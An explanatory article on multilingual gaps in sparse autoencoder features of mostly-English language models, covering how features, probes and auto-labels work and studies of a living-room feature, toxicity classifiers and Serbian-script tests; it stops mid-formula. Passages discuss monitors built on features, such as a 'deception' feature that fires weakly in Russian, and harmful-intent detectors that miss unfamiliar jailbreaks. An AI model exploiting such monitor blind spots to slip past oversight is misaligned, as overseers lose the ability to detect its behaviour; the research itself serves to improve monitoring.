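# Multilingual gaps in language models trained mostly on English, and how they appear in interpretability features

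## Models trained mostly on English, and the features read from them

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature in Google DeepMind's language model Gemma 2 9B that responds to the English phrase "living room". The feature did not activate when they gave the model the French translation.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing in the text, such as a place, a grammatical form or a bug in code. Researchers find features with a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, and use them to see what a model is processing. Some would also like to use features to warn of problems. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) imagines a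 researcher who monitors a model through a feature labelled "deception", but the feature responds more weakly in Russian and even more weakly in Serbian Cyrillic. This concern applies widely because many models, and many of the sparse autoencoders built for them, were trained mostly on English text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token, according to *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*.

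Each layer reads the vector it receives and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately. By the middle of the network, the vector at "room" can therefore also record that "living" came just before, along with a good deal about the rest of the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

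The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the weights that interact with it, without changing what the model does. Single neurons in the MLP layers are often no easier to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each its own *direction* and letting the directions overlap a little. To find out what a vector contains, one then has to look for directions.

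Models trained mostly on English text can also answer in French or Hindi. According to earlier research summarised in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), early layers map the input into a representation that languages share, middle layers operate on that representation, and late layers turn the result into a particular language. If this is right, a model can learn what a living room is mostly from English, and a much smaller amount of French text may be enough for it to learn to map French into the shared representation and back.

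Qian and Scherrer tested part of this account on Gemma 3 4B. They used Belebele, a reading test with the same passages in many languages, and chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Accuracy was 22% when they copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from unrelated questions, accuracy levelled off at 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

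That is weaker evidence for shared meaning than it looks, because the copied vector may hold little more than the letter of the right answer. But a translation test, which has no answer letters, pointed to the same layer. In that test, the vector came from a run in which the model had translated the same sentence well from a different language. On chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the output scored 4.4 points higher with this vector at layer 17 than with one from an unrelated sentence.

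### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes one vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a fixed place in the model, usually the residual stream after a chosen layer, and tries to rebuild it from a handful of directions. It picks these from a *dictionary* of many thousands or millions. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the general form in two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

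$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. The dot product of that row with $\mathbf{x}$, plus a bias, gives the feature's *pre-activation*, a measure of how well the vector matches what the feature detects. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from whatever is left:

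$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space. Each feature has two vectors, one for detecting the feature and one for rebuilding the activation, and the two can differ.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

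The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without some constraint of this kind, the task would be trivial, because a dictionary larger than the vector could copy its input. One common choice for $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations, often with each multiplied by the length of its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Another is the L0 penalty, which counts the active features.

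The autoencoder learns a direction for a concept, such as living rooms, if that direction helps rebuild the activations that the training text produces. This loss doesn't specify which concepts to learn. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped a dictionary of 16,384 features for one of Google's Gemma models and found that many concerned programming. They suspect that this reflects the training data.

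Even very large dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations only approximately. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

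### When a feature fires

A feature *fires* on a token when its activation is above zero. The condition for firing depends on the rule $\sigma$, which differs between the common designs.

The original rule, ReLU, keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero, so a feature fires on any positive match, however slight. Rajamanoharan and colleagues object that when a concept is absent, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, so ReLU produces false positives. The L1 penalty usually used with ReLU also shrinks every activation, including the correct ones.

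*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features in advance, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error and no sparsity penalty. A feature fires only if its value ranks in the top $k$, so it can stop firing either because it matches the input less well or because other features match it better.

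JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, which may be well above zero. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these thresholds with an L0 penalty, using an approximate gradient because a step function has no useful gradient.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one mixed design, which keeps only the largest feature values across a whole batch of training examples. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a feature no longer depends on what else is in the batch.

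A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the dictionary has five features. Given a sentence about a living room, the model produces the vector $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1, -1)$. Feature A has encoder vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and bias $-0.5$, so its pre-activation is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The other rows are computed the same way.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK (k = 2) | JumpReLU (threshold) |
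|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: living rooms | (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (0.8) |
| B: past tense | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (0.3) |
| C: sport | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |
| D: buildings | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 (1.2) |
| E: numbers | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |

ReLU leaves A, B and D active, TopK leaves A and D, and JumpReLU leaves A and B. Under JumpReLU, if A has direction $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$, B has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the decoder bias is zero, the decoder returns $1.5 \times (0.8, 0, -0.6) + 0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.5, 0.4, -0.9)$. This is close to the original vector, with a squared error of 0.62.

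### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without descriptions. Since nobody can inspect millions of them by hand, a language model usually writes the descriptions, a procedure known as auto-interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 short snippets with the activating tokens marked and asked for a short description. To score the description, they gave it to a language model and asked which of several other snippets would activate the feature. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

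A feature's label depends on which text snippets the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the examples that activate a feature most strongly often yields a clear description that misses part of what the feature responds to, while using examples from every level of activation can yield a description too broad to be useful. *np_max-act-logits*, one of the labelling methods at the feature directory Neuronpedia, uses the strongest examples. It shows the labelling model 24 tokens around the point of maximum activation, plus the ten output tokens most associated with the feature. If those passages are all in English, the label will be based only on English text, but it will still read "living rooms" rather than "living rooms, in English".

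Scoring a feature does not necessarily reveal that it misses text in other languages. Templeton and colleagues distinguish a feature's *specificity* (whether the concept is present when the feature fires) from its *sensitivity* (whether the feature fires when the concept is present). To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3, and the strong activations matched the proposed descriptions very well. They found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. A feature that does not fire on a translation lacks sensitivity, so it can score very well on specificity and still miss every French sentence about its concept.

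A feature can also respond to the same subject in several languages. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. It was the most active feature on average in every example. The researchers chose this single feature for its clear meaning, so the result is little evidence of how common such features are, but it does show that features need not be tied to English.

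### Inspecting, classifying and steering

Most people who look at features do so through Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin. Users can search over 50 million features and other vectors, and the site hosts dictionaries from several groups, including Gemma Scope 2 from Google DeepMind, Qwen Scope from Alibaba and Llama Scope from a team at Fudan University. Each feature's page lists the texts on which it fires most and, for many features, an automatic label. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that visitors can also run a feature on their own text, so they can compare its activity on a sentence and its translation.

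Researchers also use features for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by setting a feature to a value it would not otherwise have. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In another experiment, they held a feature for code errors at a strongly negative value while the model read code containing a bug, and the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Steering shows that a feature affects what the model does, whereas a list of the texts that activate the feature shows only a correlation.

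The remaining use of features is classification. A feature's activation can serve as a score. For a living-room feature, a high score means the text is about living rooms and zero means it is not. Kantamneni and colleagues built such classifiers by picking the features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and fitting a logistic regression on them. The obvious alternative is a *dense probe*, a linear classifier on the full activation vector, without a sparse autoencoder. For example, one can fit a logistic regression to the residual-stream vectors at the last tokens of 500 sentences that mention a living room and 500 that do not. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches in the usual way, on the last token of each text, the feature-based classifiers outperformed dense probes on only about 2% of datasets.

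They compare classifiers by *AUC* (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With an AUC of 0.9, a living-room detector ranks a sentence about a living room above one that isn't nine times out of ten. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can also reveal a bad label. One feature reached 0.989 on a task about recognising Italy, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

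Two more tools are specific to comparisons between languages. *Parallel text* is the same content in several languages, so that a difference in the features cannot come from a difference in subject. The FLORES+ collection, for example, gives one news sentence in English along with professional translations of it into Russian and Serbian. *Jaccard overlap* measures how similar two sets of active features are. If $A$ and $B$ are the features that fire on two texts, then

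$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 12 features fire on an English sentence and 10 on its French translation, and 6 of these are the same, the overlap is 6 out of 16 distinct features, or about 0.38. The measure ignores how strongly each feature fires, so a feature that barely misses its threshold on one of the sentences counts the same as one that doesn't respond to it.

### A gap in the model or a gap in the dictionary

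When the living-room feature does not fire on French text, the gap may be in the model or in the dictionary. If the model does not represent the concept when it reads French, a better tool for reading features would not find it either. But the model may well handle the French sentence perfectly if the information is in the residual stream and the dictionary fails to pick it up.

When a feature for living rooms fires on English text but not on French, a dense probe can help show whether the problem is in the model or the dictionary, because the probe uses the whole activation vector and doesn't depend on the dictionary. If a probe trained on English sentences also detects living rooms in French ones, the model represents the concept in French, along a direction at least partly shared with English, and the problem is in the dictionary. If that probe fails but one trained on French examples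 succeeds, the model represents the concept in French but elsewhere in the space. If both probes fail, the problem is more likely in the model, though the information might still be at another layer or token. The dictionary also needs checking, since it may contain a different feature that fires for living rooms in French.

Probes show that information is readable, but the model may not use it. Qian and Scherrer tested for use with patching experiments. At layers 15 and 16 of Gemma 3 4B, adding a single direction to the residual stream switched many of the model's translations into English, but no set of sparse features reproduced the effect. At later layers, the features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, yet changing the vector at that position did not change the language of the output. Qian and Scherrer also stress that no analysis of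 features can detect what the autoencoder fails to rebuild, the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

The two gaps can also add up. Suppose the French sentence in the toy case gives the vector $(1.2, 1, -1)$, which represents the living room somewhat more weakly than the English one does. The pre-activation of feature A drops from 1.5 to 0.7. Feature A still fires under ReLU, and under TopK it is still the strongest of the five. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8, its activation is zero, as it is for a sentence about football.

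## Detectors built on English text and tested on translations

The living-room feature is number 122774 in a dictionary of about 131,000. While testing whether features make good classifiers, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this one failed in French. They had collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. In most experiments they trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of text, but for eight tasks they deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. They replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, for example, and in three of the eight they changed the language.

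### The living-room test

In each of the three translated tasks, classifiers detect whether a text contains a particular phrase: "living room", "social security" or "control group". For the living-room task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained the classifiers only on English, using up to 1,024 examples, and tested them on prompts translated into French. Each translated test set had 300 examples.

The activations came from the last token of each prompt at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes had done best. The dictionary, from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU and has about 114 features active on an average token. Kantamneni and colleagues picked it because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its features, although other dictionaries were better for classification. In their English tests, dictionaries with more active features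 gave better classifiers, so a denser one might have done somewhat better in French too.

On English test prompts, feature 122774 alone had an AUC of 0.99. On the French ones it had 0.64.

That is poor, but it is not quite silence. If the feature had stayed at zero on every French prompt, all the prompts would tie and the AUC would be 0.5. Suppose, to keep things simple, that it never fires on a prompt without a living room and fires on a share $r$ of those with one. A positive example then outranks a negative one whenever the feature fires, and ties with it otherwise:

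$$\text{AUC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r)$$

An AUC of 0.64 gives $r = 0.28$, so the feature's *miss rate*, the share of living rooms it fails to detect, would be 72% in French. By the same formula, it would be 2% in English.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the feature responds to the English phrase rather than the idea. They had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the feature on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one. They don't explain why the feature still scores 0.64 on the French prompts. French has more than one word for a living room, and other words in a sentence may help activate the feature, so it could still respond to some French text.

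### Checking for spurious features

A classifier built from several features can also fail in French because some of those features have little to do with living rooms. If the English examples with the phrase differ from the others in subject or style, a feature for that difference will look useful in training but won't help on other text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation before they attributed the failure to the living-room feature.

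The researchers took the eight features that differed most between English examples with and without the phrase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank features low if they looked spurious given the change of language. The researchers built classifiers from the top-ranked feature alone, then the top two, and so on up to all eight.

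| Rank by o1 | Description (shortened) | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | computer and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
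| 8 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Some of these features do look spurious. If its description is right, the feature for computer terms should not score 0.92 on living rooms, and in French it does slightly worse than chance. But removing such features barely helped. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the classifier's French AUC by 0.024, while the living-room feature by itself had lost about 0.35 between English and French. Pruning gained 0.052 on a logical-entailment task with a different kind of shift, and it failed on a task about politicians. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the good feature's failure to carry over, rather than the spurious features.

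Oddly, the laboratory equipment feature in the last row of the table scores as well in French as the living-room feature, even though o1 thought it least relevant. Either its description is wrong or the French test set has some quirk that the feature picks up, and the researchers did not look further. With 300 examples, a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. But if the test set has a quirk, it may partly explain the 0.64 as well.

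On average across the eight tasks, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on the shifted data than the features did. *SAE Probing: What is it good for?* (2024), an earlier post on the project by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, reported that the difference between features and ordinary probes was within the margin of error for most of the shifted tasks, but that the features did clearly worse on translations. Each classifier in that post used 100 features from a dictionary of about a million, so the weakness isn't limited to the smaller dictionary or to classifiers with only a few features.

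Kantamneni and Engels also describe a second feature of this kind. It detected the phrase "control group" in English with an AUC of 1 but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the mostly English text used to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries. That is plausible, but they did not train a dictionary on other languages to test this explanation.

The evidence comes from two features in one layer of one model, on tasks that all concern fixed phrases. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main English experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, but not the translated ones. Fixed phrases may also be an unusually hard case. A feature that detects the words "control group" would work perfectly in English, but we would not expect it to fire on the French "groupe témoin". A feature for a broader idea might do better, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

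### What sparse probing tests

These experiments are examples of *sparse probing*, in which a classifier may use only a few features. Researchers disagree about whether such a classifier's poor performance on new data shows that the dictionary has split up the model's activations in the wrong way.

In a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the detectors on new data containing unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The new data therefore differed in style, not language. Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors built on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors built on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but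 did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that experiments like this do not test whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features is right. Even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, he would not expect a classifier built on a few of its features to generalise much better than a dense probe. He thinks the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use.

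One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and if linear probes can do it and features can't, "that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have accepted features that did nearly as well as the probes, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the dictionary lacked the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the dictionary is bad. He said he was also pessimistic because of missing features, low sensitivity and failures on other tasks.

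A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their paper, made much the same objection as Marks. The commenter also argued that using one layer for every task unfairly disadvantages classifiers that use a few features. If a concept has a clean feature only at layer 12, a dense probe at layer 20 can still combine many weakly related signals, while a classifier with a few features can't. Someone replying in the thread agreed that this favours dense probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference.

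The living-room case supports Marks's point. If the model uses one direction for living rooms in English and another for living rooms in French, a perfect dictionary would have two features. Kantamneni and colleagues chose features by comparing English examples with each other. A feature that fires only on French would be zero on all of those examples, so their procedure could never select it. The classifier would fail in French even though nothing was wrong with the dictionary. But for someone who wants to monitor the model in French, the DeepMind reply is the relevant one, because the detector still wouldn't work.

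The pruning experiment is close to the test Marks prefers, except that o1 takes the place of a person. o1 had descriptions of all eight features and sensibly ranked the living-room feature first, a choice that gained 0.024. However well o1 judged the English features, it could not have found a French feature that was not on the list.

Smith and colleagues also ran a test that partly avoids Marks's objection. They trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. These probes could use any number of features, yet they did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original vector $\mathbf{x}$, so the dictionary had lost information that mattered for the task. The same comparison on translated prompts would show how much of the gap between languages comes from this loss.

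Features sometimes do better than probes on new kinds of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines whether Gemma 2 has features for *answerability*, meaning whether a question can be answered. Probes on the residual stream beat the features on the kind of data used for training. On other kinds, the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes, so one feature's result is a poor guide to another's.

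### Classifiers built on many features

A classifier can use all of the features instead of a chosen few. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, took this approach to detecting toxic language in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. They used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features.

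Their method differs from Kantamneni's in how it uses activations as well as in the number of features. It adds up each feature's activations over every token of a text and counts the feature as present if the sum is above 1, and absent otherwise. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each feature from these binary values. A feature can thus contribute wherever in the text it fires, and firing more weakly in Spanish than in English makes no difference as long as the sum stays above 1.

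They trained a classifier on each language and tested it on that same language. They also tested the English classifier on the other four languages. The table below gives F1 scores for the base model. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important features of the English classifier and those of the other language's classifier.

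| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | With texts translated into English | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.061 |

The English classifier scored 0.969 on English text. It kept most of its performance in Russian but little in Chinese, where its score of 0.592 was not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing on evenly split data. The chat model gave similar results, with scores up to 0.024 higher.

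An overlap of 0.237 means that Russian and English share about 8 of their top 20 features, while Chinese and English share about 2. In both versions of the model, the four languages rank in the same order by overlap as by how well the English classifier works. Four languages are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if the English classifier works better in languages where its features matter more. Gallifant and colleagues instead emphasise that the English classifier does fairly well in Russian although most of the top features differ.

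In the column for translated texts, the score for German posts translated into English stayed at 0.71. If language were the only obstacle, translation should have brought it much closer to 0.945, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with language. The German texts might contain different kinds of abuse, or their annotators might have used a different standard, and a classifier trained on German data would learn those differences too. Translation may also soften insults. Either way, the difference between the first two columns probably overestimates what features lose when only the language changes.

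It is also unclear how much the classifiers gain from using thousands of features. Gallifant and colleagues compared classifiers that used all the features, classifiers that used only the 10 that differed most between toxic and harmless texts, and a dense probe. Averaged over combinations of training and test language, the full set scored 0.794 at layer 20 of the base model, the dense probe 0.792, and the 10 features 0.76. At layer 31, the 10 features scored 0.79 and the full set 0.766.

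The near-tie with the dense probe slightly overstates how well the features did, because the dense probe used only the last token while the features came from the whole text. In Kantamneni and colleagues' English tests, giving the feature-based classifiers every token raised the share of datasets on which they beat last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the dense probe also used every token.

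A classifier using as few as ten features may carry over to translations when a single feature does not, because toxic text usually contains several signs of toxicity, such as insults, threats, or talk of certain groups. The classifier combines these signs, so it can still work when some are missed. In an invented example, each of 20 features fires on 90% of toxic texts in English, on 30% of toxic texts in translation, and on 5% of harmless texts in either language. In translation, one feature alone has an AUC of $0.5 + (0.30 - 0.05)/2 = 0.625$, close to the living-room feature's score in French. But if the features fire independently, counting how many fire separates translated toxic texts from harmless ones with an AUC of about 0.99.

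Real features are not independent. If they fail in Chinese for a shared reason, such as a dictionary trained on little Chinese text, they tend to fail together, and adding more features helps much less. There is also less supporting evidence for a phrase like "living room" than for toxic language, because a text can mention a sofa without containing the phrase.

In the same example, an average of 18 of the 20 features fire on a toxic English text and 1 on a harmless one, so a sensible cut-off in English would be halfway between, at 9.5. On toxic texts in translation the average is 6, so the classifier would catch only about 5% of them with that cut-off, even though it still ranks them above harmless texts almost perfectly. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it is calculated without a cut-off, whereas F1 depends on one. A badly placed cut-off could therefore explain part of the English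 classifier's drop in performance in German or Chinese, and a few labelled examples in that language might fix it. For the same reason, comparing the 0.592 in Chinese with the 0.64 for living rooms doesn't show which detector is worse.

### A dense probe in Indonesian

Dense probes can lose very little performance when tested on translated text. In a five-week course project, Wiryadi (2026) tested probes designed to detect high-stakes conversations on evaluation datasets he had translated into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training data. He did not retrain the probes.

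On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC fell from 0.905 on English to 0.896 on translations. On Gemma 3 12B it fell from 0.897 to 0.887, also a loss of about one percentage point. The English scores come from realistic benchmarks that already differ from the synthetic conversations used to train the probes. Moving from synthetic to natural conversations lowered performance by 6–13%, more than translation did. Wiryadi considers this the more pressing concern for anyone planning to use such a probe.

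Wiryadi also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more common when the probe was wrong. On Llama, some features were 10–15% more common among the errors, and they loosely matched technical infrastructure and financial topics. On Gemma, he found no useful signal.

The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one language, Indonesian, which is written in the Latin alphabet, and it measures how well the probe ranks conversations. As with the toxicity classifier, even if the ranking is good, a cut-off chosen on English text could still flag the wrong share of Indonesian conversations. Detecting high-stakes conversations is also more like detecting toxicity than spotting a phrase, because it requires a broad judgement with many possible cues.

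### One feature, many features or the whole vector

The task, language and measure all change from one study to the next, so these results are only weak evidence for ranking a dense probe above many features and many features above one. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Dense probes outperformed the features on Kantamneni's translated phrases and did about as well as them on Gallifant's toxic texts.

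The comparison on translated phrases is more informative about the living-room feature. Dense probes trained on English did better than the features on the same translations. This suggests that the model kept information about these phrases that the chosen features missed, though it may not have kept all the information about them.

It also doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a feature for French living rooms. The toxicity study helps here because it used features from Gemma Scope, the same collection that contains the living-room feature. Its classifiers reached 0.945 when trained on German and 0.856 when trained on Chinese. Some of that performance may come from quirks of each dataset, which a classifier with so many features can easily learn. But the features must respond to something in German and Chinese text that correlates with toxicity, and they are mostly not the features that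 matter most in English.

Repeating Kantamneni's experiment with features chosen on French sentences could show whether the dictionary has a usable French feature for living rooms. If a feature reached an AUC near 0.99 in French, the dictionary would have separate features for the concept in English and French, and the mistake would be relying on the English one. If none did but a dense probe still worked, the dictionary would lack one, perhaps because the signal is present but too weak to pass any feature's threshold.

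## The same sentences in English, Russian and two Serbian scripts

The living-room and control-group results come from two features and two fixed phrases. Karne tested about 2,300 features from four layers on whole sentences, choosing only those that had already fired on the same content in both English and Russian. Even these features fired less reliably in Serbian.

Serbian suits this kind of test because people write it in two alphabets. A fixed table of letters converts Serbian Cyrillic into Serbian Latin exactly, so "дневна соба" (living room) becomes "dnevna soba". When a feature doesn't activate on a French translation, the translator may have picked a word with a slightly different meaning. That can't explain a difference between the two Serbian scripts, because the words and their meaning are the same. The model still receives very different input, since its tokeniser splits the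 words into different tokens in each script.

### Four versions of 300 sentences

Karne took 300 English sentences from FLORES+, about 100 each from news articles, textbooks and travel guides, along with their professional translations into Russian and Serbian Cyrillic. A program then transliterated the Serbian into Latin script, giving four versions of each sentence.

Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated partner. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, and rewrote the ones that didn't. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and most of their corrections changed one to three words. The unrelated partner is another FLORES+ sentence of similar length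 in the same language and script. It shows how often features fire regardless of what the sentence is about. The full set has 3,600 texts.

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Karne used dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* describes as covering every layer of Gemma 3. These dictionaries use JumpReLU and have 16,384 features each. For every text, Karne recorded which features fired on the last token. At layer 31, Karne counted an average of about 22 features per text.

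### How much the active features overlap

Karne first took pairs of texts that differ in chosen ways and compared the whole sets of features active on each text. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across all layers. The last column gives the equivalent number of shared features, assuming 22 fire on each text.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
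| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 (0.66 in an earlier draft) | about 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

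The feature sets of an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences, although the two sentences share almost nothing but their subject matter. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines towards the output, which fits the account of a shared representation in the middle layers.

The comparisons don't fully separate the effects of language, wording and script. Changing the language also changes the words, and Karne measured the effect of wording in English but the effect of script in Serbian. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so 0.50 is probably higher than the figure for two unrelated languages would be.

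Script has the smallest effect in the table, but this depends on the size of the model. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier pilot with 30 sentences, compared five Gemma 3 models. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, feature overlap was 0.50 between the two scripts and about 0.6 between Serbian sentences and their paraphrases in the same script. Changing the script therefore changed the features more than changing the words did. In the 27B model, changing the words had the larger effect, with an overlap of 0.65 between scripts and about 0.5 between paraphrases. Research on romanised text gives script a larger role.

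The general pattern holds across several dictionaries. Karne found the same ordering with a dictionary 16 times as large, which lowered all the overlaps, and with one that lets more features fire. On Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from a different team, the average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48, but still the highest of the comparisons.

### How often a feature misses

Even when the overlap is high, a particular feature that someone relies on may not be part of it. Karne therefore followed individual features from one version of a sentence to the next.

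The test included only features that fired on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and that had a label describing content. Karne took the labels from Neuronpedia, which had them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the main set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote a second set for comparison. Another Claude model then kept the labels about a topic or meaning, such as "political leaders", and removed those about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This removed a third of the labels Sonnet 4.5 had written.

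What remains at each layer $\ell$ is a pool $P_\ell$ of pairs, each made up of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$. If $a_i(s_v)$ is the feature's activation on version $v$ of the sentence, the miss rate for that version is

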